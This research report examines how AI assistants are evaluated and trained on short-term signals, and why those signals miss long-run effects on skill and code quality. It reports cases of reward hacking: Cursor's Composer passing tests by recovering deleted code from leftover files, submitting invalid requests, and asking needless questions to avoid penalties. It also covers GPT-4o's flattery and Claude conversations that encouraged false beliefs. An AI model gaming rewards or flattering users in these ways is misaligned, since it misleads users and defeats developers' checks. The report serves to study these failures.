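*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate. Could the treatment harm the late outcome by another route? Could something else explain why the early and late results go together? Could the treatment improve the early result mainly for people whose late result does not depend on it? Harm by another route is often easy to imagine with AI assistants, because the tool can improve the early result by doing work that used to exercise or reveal a person's skill.

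**Time saved.** People who finish quickly without AI often know the work well, but someone using AI may finish quickly because they skipped the part that would have taught them something. Fan describes a June 2026 working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, listed in FutureEd's *From the Field* as "Faster Completion, Less Learning", that studied 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT was released, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. The study was not randomised, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the result.

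Time saved is a better surrogate when the lost practice does not matter and later errors do little harm. For a routine email, it may be nearly all a firm needs to know.

A grade for quality predicts later quality only if the grader looks for the faults that cause trouble later. In the consulting experiment, for example, grades for coherence were misleading. Grades are an even weaker stand-in for skill, as the junior patent lawyers' results suggest.

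People who like a tool will probably keep using it, so user satisfaction may be a reasonable surrogate for continued use. It is a poor surrogate for speed or learning, since people often misjudge both.

**Acceptance of suggestions.** A worker may accept a suggestion because it is good or because they did not check it. Acceptance looked like a sign of learning among the customer support agents who coped best with outages. But Gan and Gan cite research in which people using an imperfect decision aid followed its wrong advice and missed problems it did not flag. Experts made these mistakes too, and training did not prevent them. A high acceptance rate can therefore precede better or worse results, depending on how often the suggestions are right and how soon people discover the wrong ones.

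Passing automatic tests is good evidence that code does what the tests check, but it shows little about whether another programmer can understand the code. To find out whether test results can stand in for a measure of maintainability, researchers could compare how much work it takes to maintain AI-written and human-written code that passes the same tests over the next year. The experiment in which programmers extended other people's code came close to this, but it covered only one new feature.

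### The stock-formation gap

An index for AI-assisted work would need past records of how people used AI and how well they could work without it months later. Fan calls the main obstacle the "stock-formation gap", where "stock" means the skills people already have and "formation" means the development of new ones. The same person can be in both positions, such as an experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar library.

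AI companies have enormous records of people using the skills they already have, such as the more than four million conversations behind Anthropic's Economic Index. Fan found that recorded AI use across 670 occupations was most common in jobs that require a university degree. But the logs do not measure how well people can work without AI.

Trials measure unassisted skill, but mostly among students and beginners, and the ones Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants. They are also too short and cover too few kinds of work to show what happens in ordinary use. The logs contain early measures for millions of people but no late outcome. The trials have both, but for too few people and uses of AI to fit a reliable surrogate index.

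Ordinary school and university records do not fill the gap. Fan tried to use a public dataset that links 181 students' conversations with an AI assistant to their grades. The students did better on assignments with AI than on supervised exams without it, but exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes. The sample was also too small to compare students who used AI in different ways. Some learning platforms include their own tests, so they have usage records and test results for the same people, but general-purpose assistants have no built-in tests.

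### Designs that would observe the late outcome

The most direct approach is to keep a randomly chosen group without the tool for a year or more. A one-month version of Facebook's two-year experiment would have led to the wrong conclusion. However, the group misses out on whatever it would have gained from the tool, and METR's second trial suggests that people with the most to gain may refuse to take part.

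People in the comparison group may also use AI privately. Suppose a year of AI use lowers unassisted skill by 0.2 SD, but 30% of the comparison group use AI as much as the group assigned to it. The measured difference shrinks to 0.14 SD, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it. Randomly assigning tasks instead of people, as METR did, makes it easier to recruit participants. But this design cannot measure lasting effects on skill, because everyone works partly with AI and partly without it.

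A firm that plans to give everyone an AI tool can introduce it to teams in random order. It might start with a third of its teams in January, add another third in July and the rest the following January. The firm can then compare teams with and without the tool for a year. After that, every team has the tool, so the firm can no longer compare people's skills with those of people who never had it. But it can keep comparing errors in the documents and code that each team produced during that year for as long as it likes. The main drawbacks are the delay and the risk that teams with the tool share it, or their work, with teams still waiting.

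Neither design reveals changes in skill unless the firm also schedules tests without AI. The first test should come before anyone gets the tool, and Fan recommends that later ones check both what people remember and whether they can solve new problems. Such tests are already normal in some jobs. Gan and Gan note that every licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must pass an operating test each year.

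If 500 employees take three two-hour tests, the firm loses 3,000 hours of work. Frequent tests may also preserve the skill they measure, because answering without help is practice. Testing a different random sample of staff each time would reduce both problems, but the firm would learn less about how any one person had changed.

Fan proposes linking people's AI usage logs, with their consent, to later tests without AI. Researchers would classify each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, writing and checking, then see which patterns of use predict better or worse results. The tests could add the late outcome that the detailed logs lack. But people would still choose how to use AI, so Fan would add an experiment that randomly assigns some users to get answers, others hints, and others feedback on their own attempts. Major AI companies already offer learning modes that work partly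 this way, but Fan found no public evaluation of whether they improve learning.

The study would have to be large. A simple two-group trial needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 SD, about 800 for 0.2 SD and about 3,100 for 0.1 SD. This study would need more, because students in the same class tend to have similar results, some students will drop out, and any automatic method of classifying their conversations will misclassify some. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD and recruiting thousands of people.

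Linked logs could also be used to monitor employees or students. Fan proposes letting people opt out without penalty, keeping the data from those who grade them, deleting it after a set time, and forbidding its use in important decisions about individuals. Workplaces would need these rules just as much, because employees who fear that a manager will see their results may refuse to join or may change how they use AI.

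### Results that go out of date

A long study may describe a tool that people no longer use. Many developers had moved to coding agents within months of METR's first trial, and the results of a two-year study would have been much more out of date.

Researchers can keep the same version of the tool throughout the study, which gives a clear result, but the product they tested may no longer exist. They can also let participants update the tool, which keeps the study relevant but measures the combined effect of several versions. Sigerson and colleagues call these evolving treatments an open problem. If skill falls over two years of updates, researchers cannot easily tell whether the first version caused the decline or whether the latest version would cause one.

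The link between early and late results can also change. One expert at the platforms' workshop warned that a company might learn that people who return after seven days are more likely to be active after 60 days, and start sending a notification every seven days. This could raise the seven-day return rate without making anyone more interested in the service. An index fitted on older data would then wrongly predict a lasting gain.

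One way to limit the problem is to start a new group of participants every six months and follow each for two years, using the same early measures and the same unassisted tests. If the link between early and late results stayed stable through several generations of tools, researchers would have some reason to trust it for the next one. Athey and colleagues propose a similar resource, a public library of surrogate indices that record which early measures have correctly predicted long-run effects in past studies. The library would take years to build. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an index estimated purely from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has early measures, and many organisations have too few.

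## What are AI assistants rewarded for in training today?

Companies mostly train AI assistants on signals that arrive within an hour of the output. Some come from automatic checks, and others from users who accept a suggestion, press a heart button or complain. GitHub, Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described signals they use, along with cases where a model raised its reward in ways nobody wanted. None of their accounts describes a reward for avoiding errors that appear months later, or for how well people work once they no longer have the tool.

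| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by a person or another model | during training, before anyone uses the output | faults the rater does not look for |
| Passing tests | when the code runs | anything the tests do not check, such as how hard the code is to change |
| Accepting a suggestion | within seconds | whether the user checked it |
| Reaction in a chat | usually soon after the user reads the answer | errors the user cannot recognise, and later regret |
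| Complaint in the next message | usually within an hour | problems the user has not yet met |
| Edit still in the code | after an interval the company chooses | bugs that surface later, and costs to other people |

Developers usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves after training. Companies also use similar measurements to decide which version to release. A company that always releases the version with the highest acceptance rate will favour models whose suggestions people accept, even if acceptance was never part of the reward.

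### Ratings by people and by other models

One common method is to show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. It can then score millions of new answers without more human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained the helpfulness part of its reward this way.

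People compare the answers before anyone acts on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes preferred the answer that was more likely to give a user false beliefs or take a personal decision away from them.

A model can also do the rating, using written criteria. GitHub uses a large reasoning model to grade suggestions from Copilot's next edit feature, which predicts the next change a programmer will make. The criteria cover whether the edit is correct and whether it is easy to read on the screen. Staff regularly examine the suggestions for new kinds of unhelpful edit and update the criteria. Using a model as the grader lets GitHub train on code for which nobody has recorded the right answer. But a fault that takes months to cause trouble affects the grade only if staff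 have already learned to recognise it in new code.

Cursor's coding model, Composer, gets rewards for correct, concise code, good style and clear communication, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It loses reward for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. There is also a penalty for effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

Here x measures the model's effort, combining the amount of text it reads and writes with the number of steps it takes, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, the penalty is 2 points for 3 units of effort, 4 points for 8 units and 6 points for 15. Each extra unit adds less to the penalty on a long task, because users mind delays most when the request is simple.

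The penalty also applies to effort the model spends checking its work. Reading one more file raises the total reward only if it improves another part of the reward by more than the added penalty. If the only benefit is preventing a bug that no test or grader would catch, the extra care lowers the model's reward.

Automatic ratings can also favour something irrelevant. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with those words higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

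OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. This is likely partly because developers reused some of the model's answers as training examples. OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, and had not found the cause when it began training GPT-5.5 months later. A tendency to write code that is hard to maintain would be much harder to trace than a habit staff could find by searching for the word "goblin".

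### Passing tests

For code, developers can run automatic tests and reward the model if the program passes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to create tasks for this kind of training. An agent removes a feature from a working program that has many tests, and Composer has to write it again. Composer gets the reward if the tests for that feature pass.

As Composer improved, it found ways to pass without working out the missing code. In one task, it found a leftover file from a tool that checks Python code and recovered the description of a deleted function. In another, it took apart a compiled Java program to reconstruct the code it needed. A higher score in these cases meant that Composer had become better at finding leftover traces of the code. Cursor discovered both workarounds by using AI agents to monitor training.

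A test result also gives little information about which step caused a success or failure. An agent may take hundreds of steps before the tests run, so one bad step can have almost no effect on the final reward. Suppose Composer tries to use a tool that does not exist, gets an error message, and still finishes the task. To correct that mistake, Cursor adds a reminder of the available tools at the point where it happened and records how the reminder changes the model's likely next step. It then trains Composer to respond more as it did with the reminder, even when the reminder is absent.

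This helps with faults that Cursor can identify during training, but rewarding a model only for passing tests gives it no reason to avoid technical debt. In the earlier example, pasting the tax calculation into five screens would earn the same reward for passing tests as writing one shared calculation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* acknowledges that most coding benchmarks measure whether code works, although developers also care about its quality and readability. Rewards for style and brevity might discourage the five copies, but they still depend on judging new code.

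### Accepting a suggestion

Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to turn that keypress into a reward. Suppose they want the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can give it 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

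0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of being accepted, showing it earns an average reward of 0.15. At 10%, showing it loses 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

The signal arrives almost immediately. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Cursor's own system handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect data for the next update.

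The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about the same number in total but had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore.

GitHub's figures for three releases of next edit suggestions in 2025 show a similar pattern. Each row compares a new model with the one it replaced. We calculated the last column, assuming that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accepted.

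| Release | Rate of showing suggestions | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | no change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

The November model had the largest rise in acceptance rate but slightly fewer accepted suggestions. It may still have been better, since programmers had complained about interruptions and its suggestions may have been more useful, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell.

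GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company first optimised Copilot's code completions for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose one model suggests a closing bracket, which programmers accept 90% of the time, and another suggests 40 characters of code, which they accept 40% of the time. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but it saves programmers an average of 0.9 characters per suggestion, compared with 16 for the second.

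GitHub therefore added a measure of accepted and retained characters, which counts how much of a suggestion stays in the programmer's final code. A later model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions full of unnecessary comments. GitHub now penalises such comments. Counting characters would not have exposed the problem, because a comment that nobody deletes counts as much as working code.

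Signals from later in the process can be harder to train on. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, which show code close to its finished form. The model too often made no suggestion and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests leave out the order in which programmers made their edits, the attempts they abandoned, and most of the moments when the best action was to do nothing. GitHub got better results from recordings of volunteers at work.

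### Reactions in a chat

Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one. They used this set to train a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart. They then combined the model's score with rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested three versions of the chatbot on real users.

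| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People often use a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not asked to leave.

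Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to remain users. New users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later. That is the difference between, for example, a 30% chance of staying and a chance of about 31.6%. But people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts and return more often, so a chatbot that attracts more hearts will not necessarily keep more users.

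A user's return also does not prove that the answers were right. The reward model for hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues hope to train on longer-term measures such as retention, but warn that these are much harder to model.

OpenAI had a more visible failure with user ratings. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter users, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings had probably amplified the problem.

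A small shift in the reward weights can change which answer scores higher overall. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Both scores are the same in every row, but above 20% the training favours flattery.

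OpenAI's checks before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. Two days after the full release it was clear that something was wrong, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring an older version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

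### Whether an edit stays and what the user says next

Cursor also trains its Composer model on what users do after the model edits their code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses to the current model, converts them into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if it passes a set of automatic checks. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

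With this method, Cursor improved Composer 1.5 in tests that compared versions on real users. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and Cursor's account does not include margins of error or how long an edit had to stay to count.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain that Cursor measures the same two things when it tests the software around its models. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of an agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. A language model also reads each user's next message and counts the previous answer as a failure if the user pastes in an error report. It treats moving on to another feature as strong evidence of success, although a user who has not yet noticed a bug will also move on.

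Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to send invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task. Composer has to write a request in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid request, so those examples could not lower Composer's reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

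Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good loses 0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores better even when the request is clear. The share of Composer's responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Cursor deliberately gave its Tab model the same kind of incentive, so that it would show nothing when unsure.

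### How much users can notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to detect. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and complain when the model does not help, so each attempted hack gives the company something to fix. They also point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the agent, and training on real use avoids the need to simulate that person.

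The argument is strongest for faults that immediately get in the user's way. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets an unnecessary question will be annoyed within a minute. But Cursor says it caught this hack through its own monitoring of the edit rate. The training that produced the hack had included users' reactions.

The GPT-4o episode supports both sides. Within two days, the full release exposed a problem that OpenAI's benchmarks had missed. But users in the earlier test had rated the model favorably despite the problem, and their ratings helped persuade OpenAI to release it.

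Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in ratings of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Among 1.5 million conversations, the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

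In one group of about 50 cases, people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and many later said they regretted it. In another group of about 50, people acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, and most still held those beliefs in the conversation. The researchers could see regret only if the user returned to the same chat to express it. Most of the risk was in personal matters such as relationships, so these findings are indirect evidence about work.

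Users also misjudge AI's effect on their work. The developers in METR's first trial might well have given a thumbs-up to tools that had slowed them down. A programmer who learned less about a new library because AI wrote the code cannot report that loss until they notice it. Other problems affect people who never rate the assistant, such as a colleague who has to clean up the code a year later.

More feedback of the same kind would not fix this. Millions of accepted suggestions can give Cursor a very precise estimate of what users accept, but they can't show which suggestions will cause a bug in three months. Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Users usually want code that will still work, and that someone can still change, long after the session in which they accepted it.

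Longer tasks may improve the training signal. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions are short. As agents work for hours without supervision, Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often but to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. A user who tests a finished feature can find faults that nobody would see in one changed line, though technical debt would still take longer to appear.

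Fast training also makes late feedback harder to use. Cursor wants its training data to come from the current model, because data from older versions makes training less reliable and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. At one update every five hours, a model could go through 432 updates in 90 days. If a user then reported a serious bug in code from the start of that period, the code would have come from a version hundreds of updates old.

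## Which training signals could capture long-run results?

A developer who wants to reward an assistant for results that appear months later has to wait for them, predict them or simulate them. Researchers have tried all three but have mostly used simulation, because real long-term results are slow and expensive to collect. The main exception is Spotify, which used two months of real listening to improve its podcast recommendations.

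### Long tasks and late results

When a long task ends in a single score, the developer has to work out which steps deserve the credit. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) does this by calculating how likely the model was to take each action, first with the information it had at the time and then with the final outcome added to the prompt. If adding the outcome raises an action's likelihood from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. If the average ratio for the whole task is 1.2, the action gets a weight of 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, which increases its share of the credit.

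A small model trained this way completed 96% of simulated household tasks and 79% of simulated shopping tasks, both more than five percentage points higher than an earlier method. But each task lasted at most 50 steps, and the score was available as soon as the task ended.

To use a bug that appears three months after an agent finishes its work as a training signal, somebody has to notice the bug and trace it to the agent's code, which other people may have changed in the meantime. Better ways of dividing up the final score do not help if that score leaves out the bug.

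### Rating advice after its consequences are known

When people rate an assistant's advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. For example, a shopping chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by simulating what happens next before asking for the rating.

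If U is how well things turn out for the user, the two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

rating at once ≈ average U, given what the user believes after the chat

rating in hindsight ≈ average U, given what a separate model predicts will happen

The chatbot can change what the user believes, but the separate model predicts the outcome without the chat as input. Even if that model makes mistakes, the chatbot cannot influence them.

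In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, and a simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer bought one product or none, and the simulation then revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. A simulated judge chose the better of two such conversations, and Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these choices for training. The language model Llama 3.1 70B served as both the judge and the model of the world, so the training used no human ratings.

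The researchers scored each purchase by its true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 gets 0.8. When they trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

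They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a product requirement, questioned a randomly assigned chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

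| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | Regret | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected nothing else would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can change what a model learns, but shopping is an easy case. The outcome was a single fact about a product, and participants learned it a moment after they decided. The researchers also set the requirement the product had to meet, and participants risked none of their own money.

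Applying the method to reports or code would also weaken its main protection. In the shop, the outcome depends on the television, so the simulator can ignore what the chatbot said. To predict whether a report will cause trouble, a simulator would have to read the report, and the assistant could learn to write reports that look safe to the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes would need more elaborate simulations.

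### Learning before the late result arrives

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, which it measures by counting the days they listen in the 60 days after they discover a show. For a new podcast, the first complete result takes two months. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn from the days that have already passed. A bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results.

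The method starts with a belief about new shows based on how people listened to earlier ones, and updates it as each day's listening comes in. With only one early measure, the update would be

new estimate = μ_R + [Cov(R, E) ÷ (Var(E) + noise)] × (E − μ_E)

R is a show's average number of listening days over 60 days, and E is its average over the first ten. μ_R and μ_E are the averages of R and E across earlier shows. Cov(R, E) measures how R and E vary together, Var(E) is the variance of E between shows, and the noise is the uncertainty in E when a show has few listeners.

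Suppose earlier shows averaged 6 listening days over the full period and 2 over the first ten days, with a covariance of 0.8 and a variance in E of 0.25. A new show averages 2.5 days in its first ten. If it has so many listeners that the noise is close to zero, the estimate is 6 + (0.8 ÷ 0.25) × 0.5 = 7.6 days. If it has few listeners and the noise is also 0.25, the estimate rises only to 6.8. Spotify's version uses the whole sequence of 60 days and tracks each estimate's uncertainty.

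Zhang and colleagues prove that the method's benefit depends on V, the amount of information the early days provide about the final result. In the simplest case, their upper limit on the loss from bad recommendations is multiplied by e^(−V). This lowers the limit by 63% when V = 1, but the method has no advantage over waiting when V = 0.

Spotify tested the method in a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group received recommendations from a system that could learn only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. For recently released shows, the new method led to over 50% more listening days per appearance on a user's screen, counted over the next 60 days. Across all shows the increase was 7%, although people discovered slightly fewer new shows. The tested version ranked shows by their current estimates and did not recommend uncertain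 ones to learn more about them.

The early data were useful because Spotify already had complete records for similar shows. In a simulation using Spotify's data, when the method started without knowledge from such records, it did about as badly as waiting 60 days. A developer of AI assistants has no comparable records of how people's skills change. Records of people who practised without AI could also lead to wrong predictions, as the Turkish maths trial showed.

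Spotify also recommends podcasts that thousands of people hear (the median show in the researchers' data had 5,800 listeners), so it can learn something about one listener from another's behaviour. An assistant usually writes each answer for one person, so a developer would have to learn about general ways of helping, such as giving hints first or always explaining code.

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) proposes using fast, plentiful feedback to train a small family of systems that all work reasonably well, then using slow, scarce feedback on long-run results to choose which system to use for each person. In a calculated example of a system with 50 settings, if fast feedback is enough to set 49 of them well, learning the last one takes about 98% fewer long-run results than learning all 50 from long-run results alone.

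One test used simulated conversations with different kinds of user, such as a child or an expert. One language model rated each reply as the fast feedback, and another judged the whole conversation after five turns. The system used the later judgments to choose how to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm for each kind of user. This produced better conversations than using the same balance for everyone. Training only on ratings of single replies could make the whole conversation worse, because replies that seemed acceptable individually could be harmful together.

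Rastogi and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated restaurant adviser and on video recommendations for 1,174 real users' profiles. They simulated the long-term results in both tests, and they name the lack of public data with real long-term results as a limitation.

The method has been suggested for tutoring chatbots and could be adapted for work. Fast feedback could train three versions of a coding assistant: one that writes the code at once, one that explains each step, and one that asks the programmer to try first. Testing the programmers without AI three months later could then show which version suits which programmers. Choosing among three versions needs far less data than using the test results to train every detail of the assistant's behaviour.

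### Simulated futures for code

Developers can simulate years of changes to a program in much less time by asking an agent for one change after another. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python files. It then has to add JavaScript and C++, more complex searches, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. The agent keeps its own code from stage to stage but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. If it built the first version around Python alone, it may have to rewrite much of the code later.

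Orlanski and colleagues also score the quality of the code. Their erosion score measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already very complex. Each function gets a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is the number of independent routes through the function, which grows with each added condition. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 19 and 100 lines, and ten with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 190 and the small ones have 100 between them, so erosion is 190 ÷ 290, or about 66%.

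Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. A line counts once even if it matches several patterns.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This is a strict measure, because the tests for each stage include those for all earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. If only the new tests at each stage are counted, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

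Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because nearly identical code was repeated for each of seven options. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source projects. The scores also rose faster for agents, but a stage that adds a major feature is not equivalent to the steps between sampled versions of an established project.

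Instructions to avoid wasteful code improved the scores without making the programs more successful. For GPT 5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of fully correct stages fell from 29 to 18. With the instructions, both problems started at a lower level but generally still grew.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from the history of real open-source projects, on average 233 days apart. Agents have up to 20 rounds to get from the older version to the newer one. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and another changes the code.

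The score for a round is the share of the gap that the agents have closed. If the old version passes 100 tests and the new one 150, code that passes 130 scores 0.6. If the agents break existing features and the code passes only 90 tests, the score is −0.1. Chen and colleagues combine the rounds into an EvoScore,

EvoScore = Σ γ^i × a_i ÷ Σ γ^i

where a_i is the score in round i. A value of γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With γ = 1 they tie at 0.5, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.46 and the second 0.54.

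As γ increased, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the study's rankings of 20 models, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the projects without breaking something that had worked, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

Agents tend to finish the easy changes first, so low scores in later rounds do not prove that earlier code was bad. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) separates these explanations by measuring how earlier changes affect what later agents achieve on the same task. Most of the harm came from tests that were already failing when the next agent took over. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and the damage grew over successive tasks. When the earlier code had passed its tests, none of the static properties the researchers examined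 predicted whether it would hinder the next task.

This is a serious objection to using erosion or verbosity as a reward. A model could lower its erosion score without making the code easier to change. In the earlier example, splitting the large function into two with a complexity of 10 each would reduce erosion from 66% to zero, even if a programmer still had to read both to understand either. The finding also fits the experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which programmers extended AI-assisted code about as easily as other code. Erosion may still matter over years or to human readers, but the evidence is stronger for rewarding agents that keep old tests passing.

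Neither SlopCodeBench nor SWE-CI trains a model on its scores. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for coding models, recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing reported problems, and other signals as support. A developer could extend this by also rewarding the first version of a program for the tests that later versions pass.

Simulating later requests during training would be expensive. GPT 5.5 cost $1.51 per stage in SlopCodeBench, so an eight-stage run would cost about $12. Reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same problem, and 16 attempts would cost about $193. The developer would also need to vary the later requests, or the model could learn to prepare for one particular set. Throwaway scripts would not need simulated later requests.

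### Rewarding what the user can do alone

The most direct way to protect unassisted skill is to reward an assistant when its user later succeeds without it. Most research on this approach has focused on tutors, and it shows that the details of the test matter a great deal.

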